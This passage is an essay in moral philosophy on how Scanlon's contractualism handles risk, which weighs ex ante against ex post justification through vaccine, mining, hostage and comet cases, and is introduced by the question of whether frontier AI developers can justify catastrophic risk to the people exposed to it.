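# Contractualism and catastrophic risk: what can be said to each person exposed

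## What it means to justify a risk to each person

Contractualism is a theory in moral philosophy about what makes an act wrong. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if the agent could not justify it to each person it affects. The theory is easiest to apply when everybody knows who will get hurt and how badly, but most real harm is less predictable. Each time someone drives, flies or cooks with gas, it will almost certainly hurt nobody, but occasionally it does. For about two decades, contractualists have argued over what it takes to justify a risk of harm to the person who bears it.

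The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, raise the same question on a very large scale. Some of their own leaders have said that such systems could cause a catastrophe. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Both men and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) collects these statements and adds that the eight billion people who would bear the risk have had almost no say in it.

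Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, imagines a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Doing so would save five minutes, at a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. He finds three differences: nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, the stakes there are vastly greater, and the taxi driver at least asked. He thinks all three put Altman under a stronger duty of restraint than the driver. Whether the second does so is open to dispute, since the possible benefits grow along with the possible losses.

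The third difference leads into moral theory, because it is not obvious what asking adds. Taxi drivers do not consult their passengers about every lane change, and nobody thinks this wrongs them. But passengers can expect the driver to take only risks he could defend to them. In his theory, Scanlon tries to spell out what such a defence has to look like.

### Scanlon's test

According to Scanlon's test, an act is wrong if it violates any set of general principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". The test applies to principles first and to single acts only through them. A principle here is a claim that certain reasons are good enough for acting in a certain way in certain circumstances, for example that saving time is reason enough to drive at 50 through a town.

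In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) gives his reasons for starting with principles, and two of them bear directly on risk. The first is that small effects can add up for one person. A single act of pollution may shorten someone's life by less than a minute, which seems too little to complain about, but a principle that permits the act permits everyone to do it, and the minutes add up within one life. The second is that people have strong reason to want assurance. A householder wants burglars to stay away and also wants to be able to count on it. So a person may object to a principle that would let others endanger her because of all the danger it would permit and the insecurity of living under it, as well as the particular act that ends up hurting her.

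She then has a complaint, a reason on her own behalf to reject the principle. Whether she can reasonably reject it depends on how her complaint compares with those that other people would have against the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contractualism* illustrates this with a simple case. If a principle puts a burden on me, and every alternative would put a greater burden on somebody else, a reasonable person in my place withdraws the objection. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) turns this into something close to a procedure. For each available principle, we find the largest complaint that anyone has against it. Someone can reasonably reject the principle only if that complaint is larger than any that anyone would have against some alternative. The principle that no one can reasonably reject is the one whose largest complaint is smallest.

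A person can object to a principle for reasons other than its effect on her welfare. Suppose two principles impose the same burdens, but one assigns them by race and the other by lot. Someone burdened under the first has an objection that someone burdened under the second lacks, because the first treats her race as a reason to burden her.

Scanlon also has people object on what he calls generic reasons, which are drawn from "commonly available information about what people have reason to want" rather than from personal quirks. In his example, city officials have to dig up hazardous waste near some houses, which will release enough of it to damage the lungs of anyone nearby who is outdoors. The officials put up barriers and warn everyone, but one resident, called Curious, climbs over a barrier because the warnings have made her want to look. She would have been safer if the officials had removed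 the waste in secret, so critics of Scanlon say that his theory lets her reject the policy of warning people. The contractualist reply is that officials have to justify the policy to anyone who might be in Curious's position, and such a person has good reason to want some control over the dangers she meets.

The test also includes the individualist restriction, under which only single persons' complaints count. This rule is central to the test and causes most of its trouble with risk. A thousand people with a headache each cannot combine their headaches into one larger complaint, since no one suffers the total. In Scanlon's best-known example, the Transmitter Room, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, his rescuers must turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during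 a World Cup match that millions are watching and that has an hour left to run. His injury will not get worse if they wait.

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, so they must add up the viewers' disappointment, and with enough viewers the sum will exceed Jones's pain. Under the individualist restriction, we instead compare Jones's hour of shocks with one viewer's loss of fifteen minutes of football, so Jones has the stronger claim however large the audience is.

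Bertram (2006) posted the passage on the academic blog Crooked Timber, in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, and doubted that it matched commonly held moral convictions. A commenter made the more damaging objection that the rescuers would save Jones from a harm, while the viewers would only miss a benefit. If harms matter more than benefits, that might explain part of the verdict without any ban on adding up different people's claims.

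Scanlon has since partly changed his mind, and in his 2025 paper he calls it a mistake to have barred adding across persons altogether. His reason comes from a different kind of case, in which a rescuer can reach either one stranger on a rock or five on another before the tide drowns them. If we compare each person's complaint only with the strongest single complaint on the other side, we compare one life with one life and the numbers make no difference. Scanlon now thinks that the lone stranger, in deciding whether it is reasonable to reject a principle of saving the five, must consider all five opposing reasons. Rejection is unreasonable because one of those reasons balances his own and the other four remain.

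He still keeps the core of the restriction. The ground for rejecting a principle must be one person's own reason. Many small complaints can add to the burden that rejecting a principle would impose, but they can't together be the ground for rejecting it. In Jones's case, the viewers' claims now fail for a different reason. The station may have led them to expect an uninterrupted match, or even charged them for it, but Jones's agony cancels any resulting obligation, so the viewers have no claims to add up. The number of viewers does count when the station is choosing an hour for routine maintenance.

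### Why risk is hard for the test

Jones is already in pain when the rescuers decide, but when a risky activity begins, there is no such victim yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a case called Driving. Bob lives in a large city and benefits greatly from cars. He drives to work and out of town at weekends, and he buys goods that reach the shops only because other people drive. One morning, as he walks his dog, a car hits and kills him. The driver was sober, kept to the speed limit and made no mistake, so Bob's death was bad luck.

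We may suppose that, over his whole life, Bob lost more by dying early than he gained from cars. He therefore has a very large complaint against any principle that permits driving. Others can object that a ban would mean longer journeys, less enjoyable weekends and less business for shops, but each of these burdens is smaller than dying young, and the individualist restriction does not let us add them together. So Bob can reasonably reject such a principle, and driving is wrong.

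The low probability of Bob's death does not help. If each person in a city of a million independently has a one in 100,000 chance of dying this way, ten will die on average. The probability that nobody dies is 0.99999 to the millionth power, or about one in 22,000. It is therefore almost certain that someone will end up in Bob's position, even though nobody can say who. The same problem arises for almost any useful activity if the population is large enough.

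A ban on vehicles would have victims as well. Some people would die without ambulances, and their complaints would be as large as Bob's. This is a good reason to allow ambulances, but a much weaker reason to allow drives to the shopping mall, and most driving is of that kind.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that the difficulty is general. She holds that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name. The rest work for "a handful of oddball cases" but would forbid all action if extended to ordinary conduct that carries some risk to others. Scanlon's later revision does not obviously avoid this problem. It lets the costs that a ban would impose on everybody else weigh against Bob's complaint, but only if those costs are relevant to a decision about a death, and Scanlon says that he has no general account of relevance. Millions of easier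 commutes might count for something against Bob's life, or they might be irrelevant, as the viewers' enjoyment of the football was.

A contractualist could try to avoid the problem in two ways. She might accept the conclusion and call every risky activity wrong, but people would go on driving, building and treating the sick without any guidance from her theory. Or she might apply the theory only to harms that are certain and leave risk to utilitarians, who would permit driving if it raises the expected total of well-being. Contractualism would then cover very little, since nearly all the harm that people do each other outside crime begins as a risk. It would also give up the idea that made it attractive. If Bob's widow asked why the city allowed the traffic that killed him, she would hear that the city's total well-being was higher with it, when she wanted an answer that took Bob's own reasons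 as seriously as anybody else's.

### When Bob gets his justification

The solution that contractualists have mostly explored depends on when the principle that permits driving must be justified to Bob.

We might justify the risk to Bob beforehand, perhaps before he moves to the city. He then knows that he will almost certainly enjoy the benefits of cars for a whole lifetime, and that he has a very small risk of being killed by one. This is justification ex ante. Each person can complain only about their prospect, meaning the possible outcomes for them and the probabilities of those outcomes. Bob's prospect looks good, so it would be unreasonable for him to reject it to avoid such a small risk.

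We could instead imagine justifying the risk to Bob once he knows how his life went, which is called justification ex post. His complaint is then about the death itself, and the fact that it was unlikely doesn't weaken the complaint. Scanlon favoured justification ex post in his 1998 book. According to the encyclopedia, he has since changed his view, and most contractualists now use the ex ante view or some mixture of the two.

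Steuwer objects to the claim that the ex ante view judges a risk by people's prospects and the ex post view judges it by the outcome, because a theory of risk has to guide people who do not yet know the outcome. The objection is fair, but the ex post view can be stated in a way that avoids it. The city council does not know that Bob will die, but it knows that someone almost certainly will, and before it acts it can ask what that person, whoever it turns out to be, could say against the decision. On both views, then, the council can justify its decision before anyone gets hurt. The views differ over whether it has to answer the complaint of Bob, who is identified and faces a tiny risk, or that of the eventual victim, who cannot yet be identified but is certain to die.

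In the taxi case, it makes little difference whether the risk is justified to the passengers before or after the outcome is known. They all face the same 1% risk for the same five minutes, and each would reject the jump as firmly in advance as they would if they could object after being killed. The timing matters when a risk is small for each person but close to certain to kill somebody.

Contractualists ask whether a person could reasonably reject a principle, not whether anyone does, so justifying a risk to someone does not require an actual conversation with them. Torture would be wrong even if its victim never thought to object, and a refusal makes an act wrong only if good enough reasons support it. Scanlon now somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, actual or hypothetical, when in his view it rests on the reasons people have.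 Requiring actual consent is a rival standard. Under its strictest form, which gives everyone a veto, no large project could go ahead.

Häggström's second version of the taxi story fits Scanlon's view well. The driver now proposes a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10^30 chance of being fatal, and Häggström says he would not object. The driver would wrong nobody by doing this without asking, because no passenger has a reason to reject it that could outweigh even five minutes of someone else's time. Jumping the bridge without asking, however, would wrong every passenger, even if they were all asleep.

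Contractualism still counts being asked as something people have reason to want. The residents near the waste site had reason to want a say in what they breathed, as well as reason to want healthy lungs. The eight billion people in Häggström's comparison have the same kind of reason to want a say, and a contractualist has to weigh it along with any objection they have to the risk of dying.

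## Ex ante contractualism, which judges the chances each person is given

According to ex ante contractualism, the driver owed Bob a justification for the risk, and she had one when she imposed it. His death therefore does not change whether her careful driving was permissible.

*Contractualism and social risk: how to count the numbers without aggregating* (Frick 2015) is the fullest defence of the view. Steuwer classes three other philosophers as ex ante contractualists. Aaron James (2012) defended the view against the charge that it slides into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Stephen John (2014) applied it to public health, where a measure that saves many lives may do very little for any one person. Rahul Kumar (2015) asked when exposing someone to a risk wrongs that person.

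Scanlon himself came to accept the ex ante view. In a passage from his 1998 book that Fried quotes, he had called it "obvious" what reasons a badly injured person would have for rejecting a risky principle. He changed his mind during a dispute about responsibility. Alex Voorhoeve had used an example to attack Scanlon's account of responsibility, which underlies his verdict on Curious at the waste site, and Zofia Stemplowska had offered a response. In his *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon argued that Voorhoeve's example really raised a problem about how contractualism takes risk into account. According to Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article when he changed his position.

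### How to measure a complaint

Start with one person and two principles, P and Q. Her life could go in various ways under each. We multiply the value of each way by its probability and add up the results, which gives her expected well-being under that principle. If she can expect less under P than under Q, she has a complaint against P, and the size of the complaint is the difference. We can write the same thing in terms of harms and benefits, measured against how she would fare under Q:

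complaint against P = (probability × size of each harm, added up) − (probability × size of each benefit, added up)

If the result is zero or less, she has no complaint. When more than two principles are available, we compare P with whichever of the others is best for her.

Ex ante contractualism adds only within a single person's prospect, so it still satisfies the individualist restriction. It also keeps the rest of Scanlon's procedure and changes only how complaints are measured.

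Bob's case is then easy to judge. On a scale from zero for death to ten for a full life in good health, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all ten points is an expected loss of 0.0001 points. If cars improve his life by only a tenth of a point, the benefit to him is a thousand times the expected loss.

The formula covers only how a principle affects someone's welfare. A contractualist must also weigh other objections, such as that a principle burdens someone because of her race or that nobody gave her a say.

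### The three vaccines

Frick argues for the view with a set of vaccine cases, which Rüger sets out with their numbers before attacking them. A virus will kill one million children unless we act, and we can produce only one vaccine. Vaccine 1 will save every child, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child, independently, a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying because the vaccine does nothing. Vaccine 3 is certain to save 999,000 children unharmed and to fail for the other 1,000, who carry a genetic peculiarity. We know who those 1,000 are.

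To compare the vaccines we need to say how bad paralysis is. Rüger supposes that life in full health scores ten points and life with one paralysed leg scores eight. The eight is arbitrary, but it lets us work out each child's expected well-being and the total for all the children.

| | Each of the 1,000 children with the peculiarity | Each of the other 999,000 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
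| Vaccine 1 | 8 | 8 | 8,000,000 |
| Vaccine 2 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 9,990,000 |
| Vaccine 3 | 0 | 10 | 9,990,000 |

Compared with Vaccine 1, Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of gaining two points, an expected gain of 1.998, and a 0.1 percent chance of losing eight, an expected loss of 0.008. The net expected gain is 1.99 points. Every child therefore has a complaint of 1.99 against Vaccine 1 and none against Vaccine 2, so we should choose Vaccine 2.

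Between Vaccines 1 and 3 the answer is the opposite. A child for whom Vaccine 3 will fail loses eight points if we choose it, while any other child loses only two if we choose Vaccine 1, so we should choose Vaccine 1 and accept a million paralysed legs. Rüger points out that Frick overstates the doomed children's complaint, since Vaccine 1 could only have given them a life with a paralysed leg. Rüger presumes that their complaint is therefore much weaker than one against losing a life in full health, though still decisively stronger than any other child's.

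Someone who justifies risks ex post reaches a different verdict about Vaccine 2. The chance that it saves all the children is 0.999 to the millionth power, about one in 10 to the 434th, so somebody will die. On this view, that child's complaint is larger than any complaint about a leg, so we should choose Vaccine 1 over both Vaccine 2 and Vaccine 3. Frick thinks this verdict misses an important difference. With Vaccine 2 we know that someone will die, whereas with Vaccine 3 "there is someone whom we know will die", and that identified child can object to our choice.

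His main argument for caring about the difference begins with Ann, the only child with the virus. If we cared only about her good, we would give her Vaccine 2, and so would her parents. If there is a second child with the same odds, that child's risk neither harms nor benefits Ann, so we still have every reason to give Ann Vaccine 2, and the same reason to give it to the second child. We can keep adding children until there are a million, and none of them ever acquires a reason to prefer Vaccine 1.

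Economists call the general rule behind this the ex ante Pareto principle. It says that if one option gives every person higher expected well-being than any other option does, we should choose it. The rule fits contractualism closely because we could justify following it to the people who end up harmed. If a child dies after Vaccine 2, we can tell her parents that we did what was in her best interest when we had to choose. We could not say this to any of the million children who would walk with a limp after Vaccine 1. We would have to tell them that we had paralysed them for the sake of an unidentified child who had wanted Vaccine 2 as much as they did.

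Rüger rejects the view but admits he finds this argument "very seductive". The argument also does not depend on exactly how bad a paralysed leg is. Someone who thinks it makes life only slightly worse will still prefer Vaccine 2, as long as life with the paralysed leg scores less than 9.99.

But that robustness also extends to cases in which many children would die. On Rüger's scale, a vaccine is better for each child than Vaccine 1 as long as its chance of failure is below 20 percent. If that chance were 19 percent, about 190,000 of the million children would die, and the argument from Ann's case would still favour using the vaccine. No child can complain about the 190,000 deaths, since each child's complaint concerns only his or her own odds. Anyone who finds this verdict wrong can dispute the scale, and many parents would, since few would accept a 19 percent chance of their child's death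 to avoid a paralysed leg. But if the scale is right, an objector needs a reason that no single child has beforehand.

### Procedures that are fair only in advance

The argument from Ann's case seems to have another unacceptable implication. Suppose there is no vaccine yet, and researchers can develop a perfect one only by performing fatal experiments on 1,000 of the children. They propose to choose the 1,000 by lot. Before the draw, each child has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, the same prospect that Vaccine 2 offers. If prospects are all that matters, the researchers may go ahead.

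Almost nobody believes this, and neither does Frick. He answers with a decomposition test. When a procedure consists of several actions, he requires each action to be justifiable to each person at the time someone performs it, even if everyone had good reason to welcome the whole procedure at the outset.

We can apply the test to the experiments step by step. Drawing lots is harmless in itself. The next step is to kill the particular girl whose number has come up. By then she no longer has a 99.9 percent chance of survival. She will certainly die if the researchers go on, and if they stop, she faces the same danger from the virus as everybody else. If an alternative such as Vaccine 1 is available, her complaint against the experiment is far larger than anyone's complaint against that alternative, so this step fails the test, and the whole procedure fails with it.

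Vaccine 2 passes the test because doctors never have to do anything to a child whom they know the vaccine will kill or fail to protect. Each injection is in the interest of the child who receives it, given the evidence the doctor has at the time. Driving passes for the same reason. Bob's neighbours make thousands of separate journeys, and no driver has to decide to run over Bob on any of them. So the test separates activities in which the victim is determined by chance from procedures in which somebody has to carry out a harm to a person who has already been identified.

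The test can also block rules that everyone has good reason to want. Imagine 101 miners who know that an accident will trap one of them. The company can keep money in reserve to rescue that miner, or spend it now on making the mine safer, which would cut each other miner's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The reserve would raise each miner's chance of survival by about one percentage point and the safety work by about two, so each would choose the safety work. But if the company has not yet spent the money when the accident happens, spending it on safety means leaving an identified man in the shaft. He is certain to die without help, while each of the others stands to lose only two percentage points, so the test forbids it. Ex ante contractualism therefore stops the company from carrying out a rule that, before the accident, gave every miner a better chance of survival.

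### Known victims and unknown ones

Frick discusses the second half of that story in a case called Miners. A miner, Jones, is trapped and will die unless the company pays for a costly rescue. With the same money the company could reduce the risk of death for 100 future miners from 3 percent to 1 percent each, which would save two lives on average. Frick thinks the company should save Jones.

Frick argues for this by comparing people one at a time. If we had to choose between saving Ann from certain death and reducing Bob's risk of death from 3 percent to 1 percent, we would plainly save Ann. Each of the 100 miners has the same claim as Bob, and therefore a weaker claim than Jones. We may not add the miners' claims together, so Jones has the strongest claim and the company should rescue him. Frick takes this to show that we have principled grounds for giving priority to identified victims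 over statistical ones, where we know only that some people in a group will be harmed. He thinks that giving a future victim a claim as strong as Jones's means adding up the small risks of 100 people across the different ways the future might go, and assigning the total to whoever turns out to be unlucky.

The priority can look much less attractive when the known person stands to lose something smaller than a life. Suppose that 100 villagers have to cross a minefield and exactly one of them will die. We can clear the mines, but only by a method that is certain to destroy one particular man's hand. Say that death is a loss of ten points and losing a hand is a loss of one. Each villager's 1 percent chance of death is then an expected loss of a tenth of a point. The man's complaint is ten times as strong as any villager's, so an ex ante contractualist has to leave the mines in place, even though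 a villager will die so that the man can keep his hand.

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) proposes a rule that avoids this result. As Steuwer reports her view, we may count the eventual victim's complaint at full strength when we know there will be a victim, and discount complaints only when it is uncertain whether anybody will be harmed. On this rule the villager's death outweighs the man's hand. Frick cannot accept the rule, because it would also rule out Vaccine 2. He has to say that knowing there will be a victim does not strengthen any villager's complaint, which is hard to believe in this case.

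Rüger makes the same point from the other side, by asking what difference it makes to know who the victims are. In his variant of Vaccine 3, doctors have tested all the children and found that exactly 1,000 carry the genetic peculiarity, but the computer system has broken down and nobody can match the results to the children. From each child's point of view this vaccine is as good as Vaccine 2, because each has a 0.1 percent chance of being one of the 1,000. Frick has to permit it. Yet he forbids the original Vaccine 3, in which the same children might die for the same reason, and the only difference is that the results can be matched to the children.

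Frick considers a similar case, in which a test could identify the children but would be very expensive. He holds that we may go ahead without it, because we can tell each child that there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to learn more about their case. This suggests that the ignorance has to be excusable, so a government could not make a vaccine permissible by shredding the list. Cheap tests still raise a puzzle. If Vaccine 1 is the only alternative, learning the names means that every child ends up with a paralysed leg, so every child has reason beforehand to hope that nobody runs the test.

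Rüger also imagines two such vaccines, each certain to fail for a different group of 1,000 children whom nobody can name. Nothing favours one over the other, so we pick one at random. Just before the injections, somebody restores the list for the vaccine we picked. The ex ante contractualist now has to switch, because the children on the list face certain death, and any other child would lose only a hundredth of a point in their chance of living by switching. Rüger thinks this would amount to a second lottery, held only because we happened to learn the result of the first. The doomed children can reply, with some force, that they would have a real chance of living under the other vaccine. But the children who would die in their place could say the same once somebody found the second list.

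Steuwer defends a different ex ante view that avoids part of this trouble. He gives full weight to the complaint of anyone whose fate is already settled, whether or not we know who it is. A child who carries the peculiarity is the same child whatever we decide, and can object to a certain death even if the list is lost. Steuwer discounts complaints only when the outcome is a matter of chance and nothing about the world yet fixes who will die. Frick cannot adopt this view, because he treats every probability in his cases as a measure of what we know and argues that the source of a probability makes no moral difference. Steuwer's view depends on objective chances, and Rüger doubts that there are any.

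### Whether the numbers come back in

Rüger's most serious charge is that Frick's view permits the kind of trade that contractualists set out to forbid. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. One box is made of ordinary glass, and if he shoots at it, the person inside dies. The other 25 are made of extra-heavy glass. If he shoots at those, the bullets glance off, but flying splinters permanently disfigure the people inside, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone.

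If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, every contractualist tells you to save her. Her death is far worse than any one disfigurement, and the 25 smaller complaints cannot be added together to outweigh hers. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and neither you nor the hostages know who is where. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the last box. If the villain shoots at it, each has an expected score of 25/26 of ten points, or 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each has an expected score of 9.52. As far as anyone can tell, it is now in everybody's interest that he shoot at the last box, so the ex ante contractualist must let the person inside die to spare the others a loss of half a point each.

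The choice also depends on the number of hostages. With 20 people behind heavy glass the two options are equal, and with 19 the ex ante contractualist would protect the last box again. A utilitarian switches at the same number, because 20 losses of half a point add up to one loss of ten points.

Frick denies that this is aggregation, because each hostage has a reason of her own to care how many heavy boxes there are. The more there are, the less likely she is to be in the last one. He says we count the hostages only to work out one person's odds. Rüger answers that the number of people in heavy boxes does not affect the harm any of them will suffer. He quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that when two people have a toothache, nobody suffers the sum of the two pains, and he thinks the same is true of the small harms in the heavy boxes. In Miners, by contrast, the small risks to 100 people add up to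 a death that one person suffers. Rüger concludes that if either kind of adding is objectionable, it is the kind Frick allows.

One can accept Frick's reply and still be uneasy about the verdict. Every hostage could truthfully be told that the choice was in her interest, given what anybody knew. But the person in the last box could answer that there was always a fact about who was standing there. Whether that answer succeeds depends on whether a justification has to suit what someone knows or the position she is actually in. The argument from Ann's case takes for granted that it has to suit what she knows.

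Fried generalises the charge. She says the ex ante standpoint "proves too little", because the principles that suit each person beforehand will be roughly the ones that maximise total well-being. Suppose a principle will distribute 100 people among 100 positions, some good and some bad, and each person is equally likely to land in any of them. Each person's expected well-being is then the average over the 100 positions. The principle with the highest average is therefore best for each person, and with a fixed number of people it also has the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi had defended utilitarianism on similar grounds.

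Scanlon saw this danger as early as 1982, in a passage that Fried quotes. He argues there that people may reasonably reject a principle even if a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anybody would choose it. Those who do worst under the principle, whom he calls the Losers, may be very badly off when nobody would need to be nearly so badly off under some alternative. Once Scanlon accepted ex ante complaints in 2013, he could no longer use this objection without qualification. He was left with the narrower point that actual people often do not have equal chances.

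A utilitarian is indifferent between Vaccines 2 and 3, because their expected totals are the same, and prefers both to Vaccine 1. An ex ante contractualist ranks Vaccine 2 first and Vaccine 3 last. The two theories agree when everyone faces the same odds, as in the opaque boxes, and disagree when we know that some people bear the risk and others get the benefit.

Fried concedes that such cases exist but thinks they are exceptions where bodily harm is concerned, because we usually lack information about how far a person's risk departs from the norm, or cannot act on it systematically. This is doubtful. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, an article on everyday activities that endanger others, assumes from the start that risks differ from person to person, so we cannot break a case down into a series of identical gambles as Frick does with the vaccines. Cyclists face more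 danger from cars than drivers do, and people downwind of a refinery face more than its shareholders. The extreme case is a bystander who gains nothing from the activity and for whom any risk is purely a burden. We can tell who faces more risk without knowing exactly how much more.

Fried also limits her claim by asking only whether contractualists have found a decision rule that differs from adding up costs and benefits. They may still have a different reason for the same decision, and she does not call that difference unimportant. Even if the speed limit was the same either way, the difference might matter a good deal to Bob's widow, since an official could now tell her that Bob himself stood to gain from the traffic.

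### Justifiability as one reason among several

The priority for known victims gets harder to defend as the number of unknown victims grows. Frick tests his own view with a second version of Miners that has 1,000 future miners instead of 100. In this version, rescuing Jones leads to about 20 more deaths later. Each future miner still stands to gain only a two-percentage-point reduction in risk, so Jones still has the strongest complaint. Frick admits that his theory "goes too far" here. He thinks the company should let Jones die if the number of expected deaths is high enough, but he does not say how high.

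He proposes "scaling back the ambitions of contractualism as a moral theory" rather than deriving this verdict from it. Whether we can justify an act to each person is then one moral consideration among several, including the act's effect on how well people's lives go overall. In the larger mine, the much greater loss of life outweighs the fact that Jones has the strongest complaint.

Rüger objects that this makes the theory too easy to defend. Whenever it gives an unwelcome answer, Frick can appeal to a principle outside it, so it is hard to say what would count against the theory. An ex post contractualist could do the same. She could admit that her view favours Vaccine 1 but add that a million paralysed children is too much harm to accept, so we should use Vaccine 2. The outside principle does not help with the opaque boxes either, since concern for total well-being also tells you to let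 the person in the last box die.

Frick's view has some merit. Scanlon claimed only that his theory covered what we owe to each other, not the whole of morality, and most people think that both the strength of a claim and the number of lives matter. A theory that ranks one of these reasons correctly is useful even if it does not rank them all. But Frick's addition falls inside the part of morality that Scanlon's theory was supposed to settle. If 20 expected deaths override Jones's claim and two do not, we would want to know why. The company will also have to justify to Jones its decision to leave him in the shaft, even though his complaint is still the strongest.

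## Ex post contractualism, which judges the harm someone will suffer

If the mining company leaves Jones in the shaft, it has to justify that decision to someone it can identify. Ex post contractualists think it owes the same kind of justification to a miner who will die in a later accident, even though nobody yet knows which miner that will be. Death will harm him as much as it would harm Jones, so they think his complaint is equally strong.

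Scanlon took this position in 1998. He tested a principle by comparing how heavy its burdens would be for the people who ended up bearing them with how much its benefits would matter to the people who received them, ignoring anyone's chance of landing in either group. He used probability to decide how much care people must take. For example, a driver must go more slowly past a school, where she is more likely to hit someone, than along an empty road.

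Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, defends an updated version of this position. He notes that Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's rule, which gave full weight to the villager's death in the minefield because some villager was certain to die, is close to Scanlon's 1998 view.

Part of the position's appeal is that the parents of a child who dies after Vaccine 2 can reply to Frick that the doctors knew a child would die and only didn't know which one.

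### Guardians who know everything

The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, whose example had helped to move Scanlon away from the ex post view, turned this answer into an argument about rational choice. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) begins with the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision on whether all women aged 40 to 49 should have regular mammograms. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms of testing slightly outweighed the expected benefit of catching a cancer early, so it recommended against routine screening. Without screening, each woman had better prospects, but more women would die early.

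To isolate the issue, they invent two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind unless a stranger called Teresa helps them. She can make only one of two medicines, and both boys will get it. On a scale where full sight is worth 1, the first medicine leaves each boy with impaired vision worth 0.8. The second gives one boy full sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment worth 0.65, with equal chances for each. The second medicine gives each boy an expected score of 0.825, so the ex ante Pareto principle implies that Teresa should choose it.

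Now suppose she knew that Adam would be the lucky one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she gives some priority to whoever is worse off, so she would choose the first medicine, because losing 0.15 matters more for Bill than gaining 0.2 does for Adam. If she knew that Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose the first medicine for Adam's sake. She can therefore work out in advance that she would choose the first medicine if she knew everything. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that it would be irrational to choose the other medicine just because she doesn't yet know who will be lucky. Under their Principle of Full Information, we should prefer an option now if we know that we would rightly prefer it in every possible state of the world.

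A defender of the second medicine can say that a guardian who cared only about Bill would have taken the gamble for him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardian would have agreed only out of ignorance. If Teresa knew that Bill would be the unlucky one while his guardian still thought the odds were even, she could not justify the second medicine to Bill by citing his guardian's agreement. The best guardian for Bill would know what will happen to him. Teresa cannot consult such a guardian, but she can infer that if each boy had one, the two guardians would disagree and she would side with the one who objected.

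This argument blocks a step in Frick's argument from Ann's case, where adding more children never gave anyone a new reason. With Adam alone, full information would sometimes favour the gamble and sometimes not, so the principle does not apply, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa may reasonably gamble for him. Once Bill is added, with luck opposite to Adam's, she knows in advance that one boy will lose and that with full information she would side with him.

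The vaccine cases are a little different because each child's outcome is independent of the others', so there is a minute chance that Vaccine 2 saves everyone. A doctor who knew that this would happen should use it. The principle applies only if the same preference holds in every possible state, so strictly it does not apply to a million children either. Rüger relies on a closely related rule with the same gap, and thinks that a slightly stronger version would close it. That is reasonable when the exception is so improbable. But the stronger rule depends on a view about which chances are small enough to ignore, so it is no longer only a demand for consistency.

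The argument has other limits, most of which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out. It does not apply when everybody wins or loses together. Teresa is deciding whom to help and does not put anyone in danger, so applying the argument to a driver takes a further step. The argument also depends on whether having had a chance still matters afterwards. Some philosophers think that the boy who ends up with bad sight has less to complain about if he had an even chance of full sight. On that view, Teresa should compare an outcome in which both boys have moderately bad sight with one in which, after a fair lottery, one boy sees well and the other sees badly. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that the second medicine might then be better, depending on how much the fairness of the lottery weighs against the worse-off boy's loss.

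Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also don't conclude that the Task Force was wrong about mammograms. As agents of the women they advise, its members have good reason not to recommend a test that each woman should expect to harm her. But as public officials they also have to care about the women who end up worst off. They might therefore have reason to move money from services that benefit every woman a little to reducing false alarms, until no woman should expect screening to harm her. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think this could be right even if each woman's prospects were slightly worse overall than with no screening programme.

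Rüger argues that an ex ante contractualist will sometimes make choices she can foresee regretting. Suppose a villain will either cut off one known man's hand or kill ten people picked at random from ten billion. An ex ante contractualist lets him kill the ten, since each person's risk is one in a billion. As soon as she learns their names, she wishes she had chosen otherwise, and she might even accept some extra harm to switch. Frick replies that a choice can be right because of what we did not know when we made it, and that learning the names gives us no reason to regret it. Much of the dispute between ex ante and ex post contractualism depends on whether he is right.

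### One leg against forty million small risks

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve ask what a better-informed person would choose, whereas the philosopher Michael Otsuka starts from the victim. His *Risking life and limb* (2015) discusses a series of cases that Steuwer retells with details of his own. In each, a comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions unless the government acts, and each way of stopping it harms somebody.

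In the first case, called Dust, one option releases a hazard over Florida that will cost a man named Johnson his leg. We know who he is but cannot move him in time. The other option releases dust over California, where forty million people live. Exactly one of them has a genetic predisposition that makes the dust fatal, and nobody knows who.

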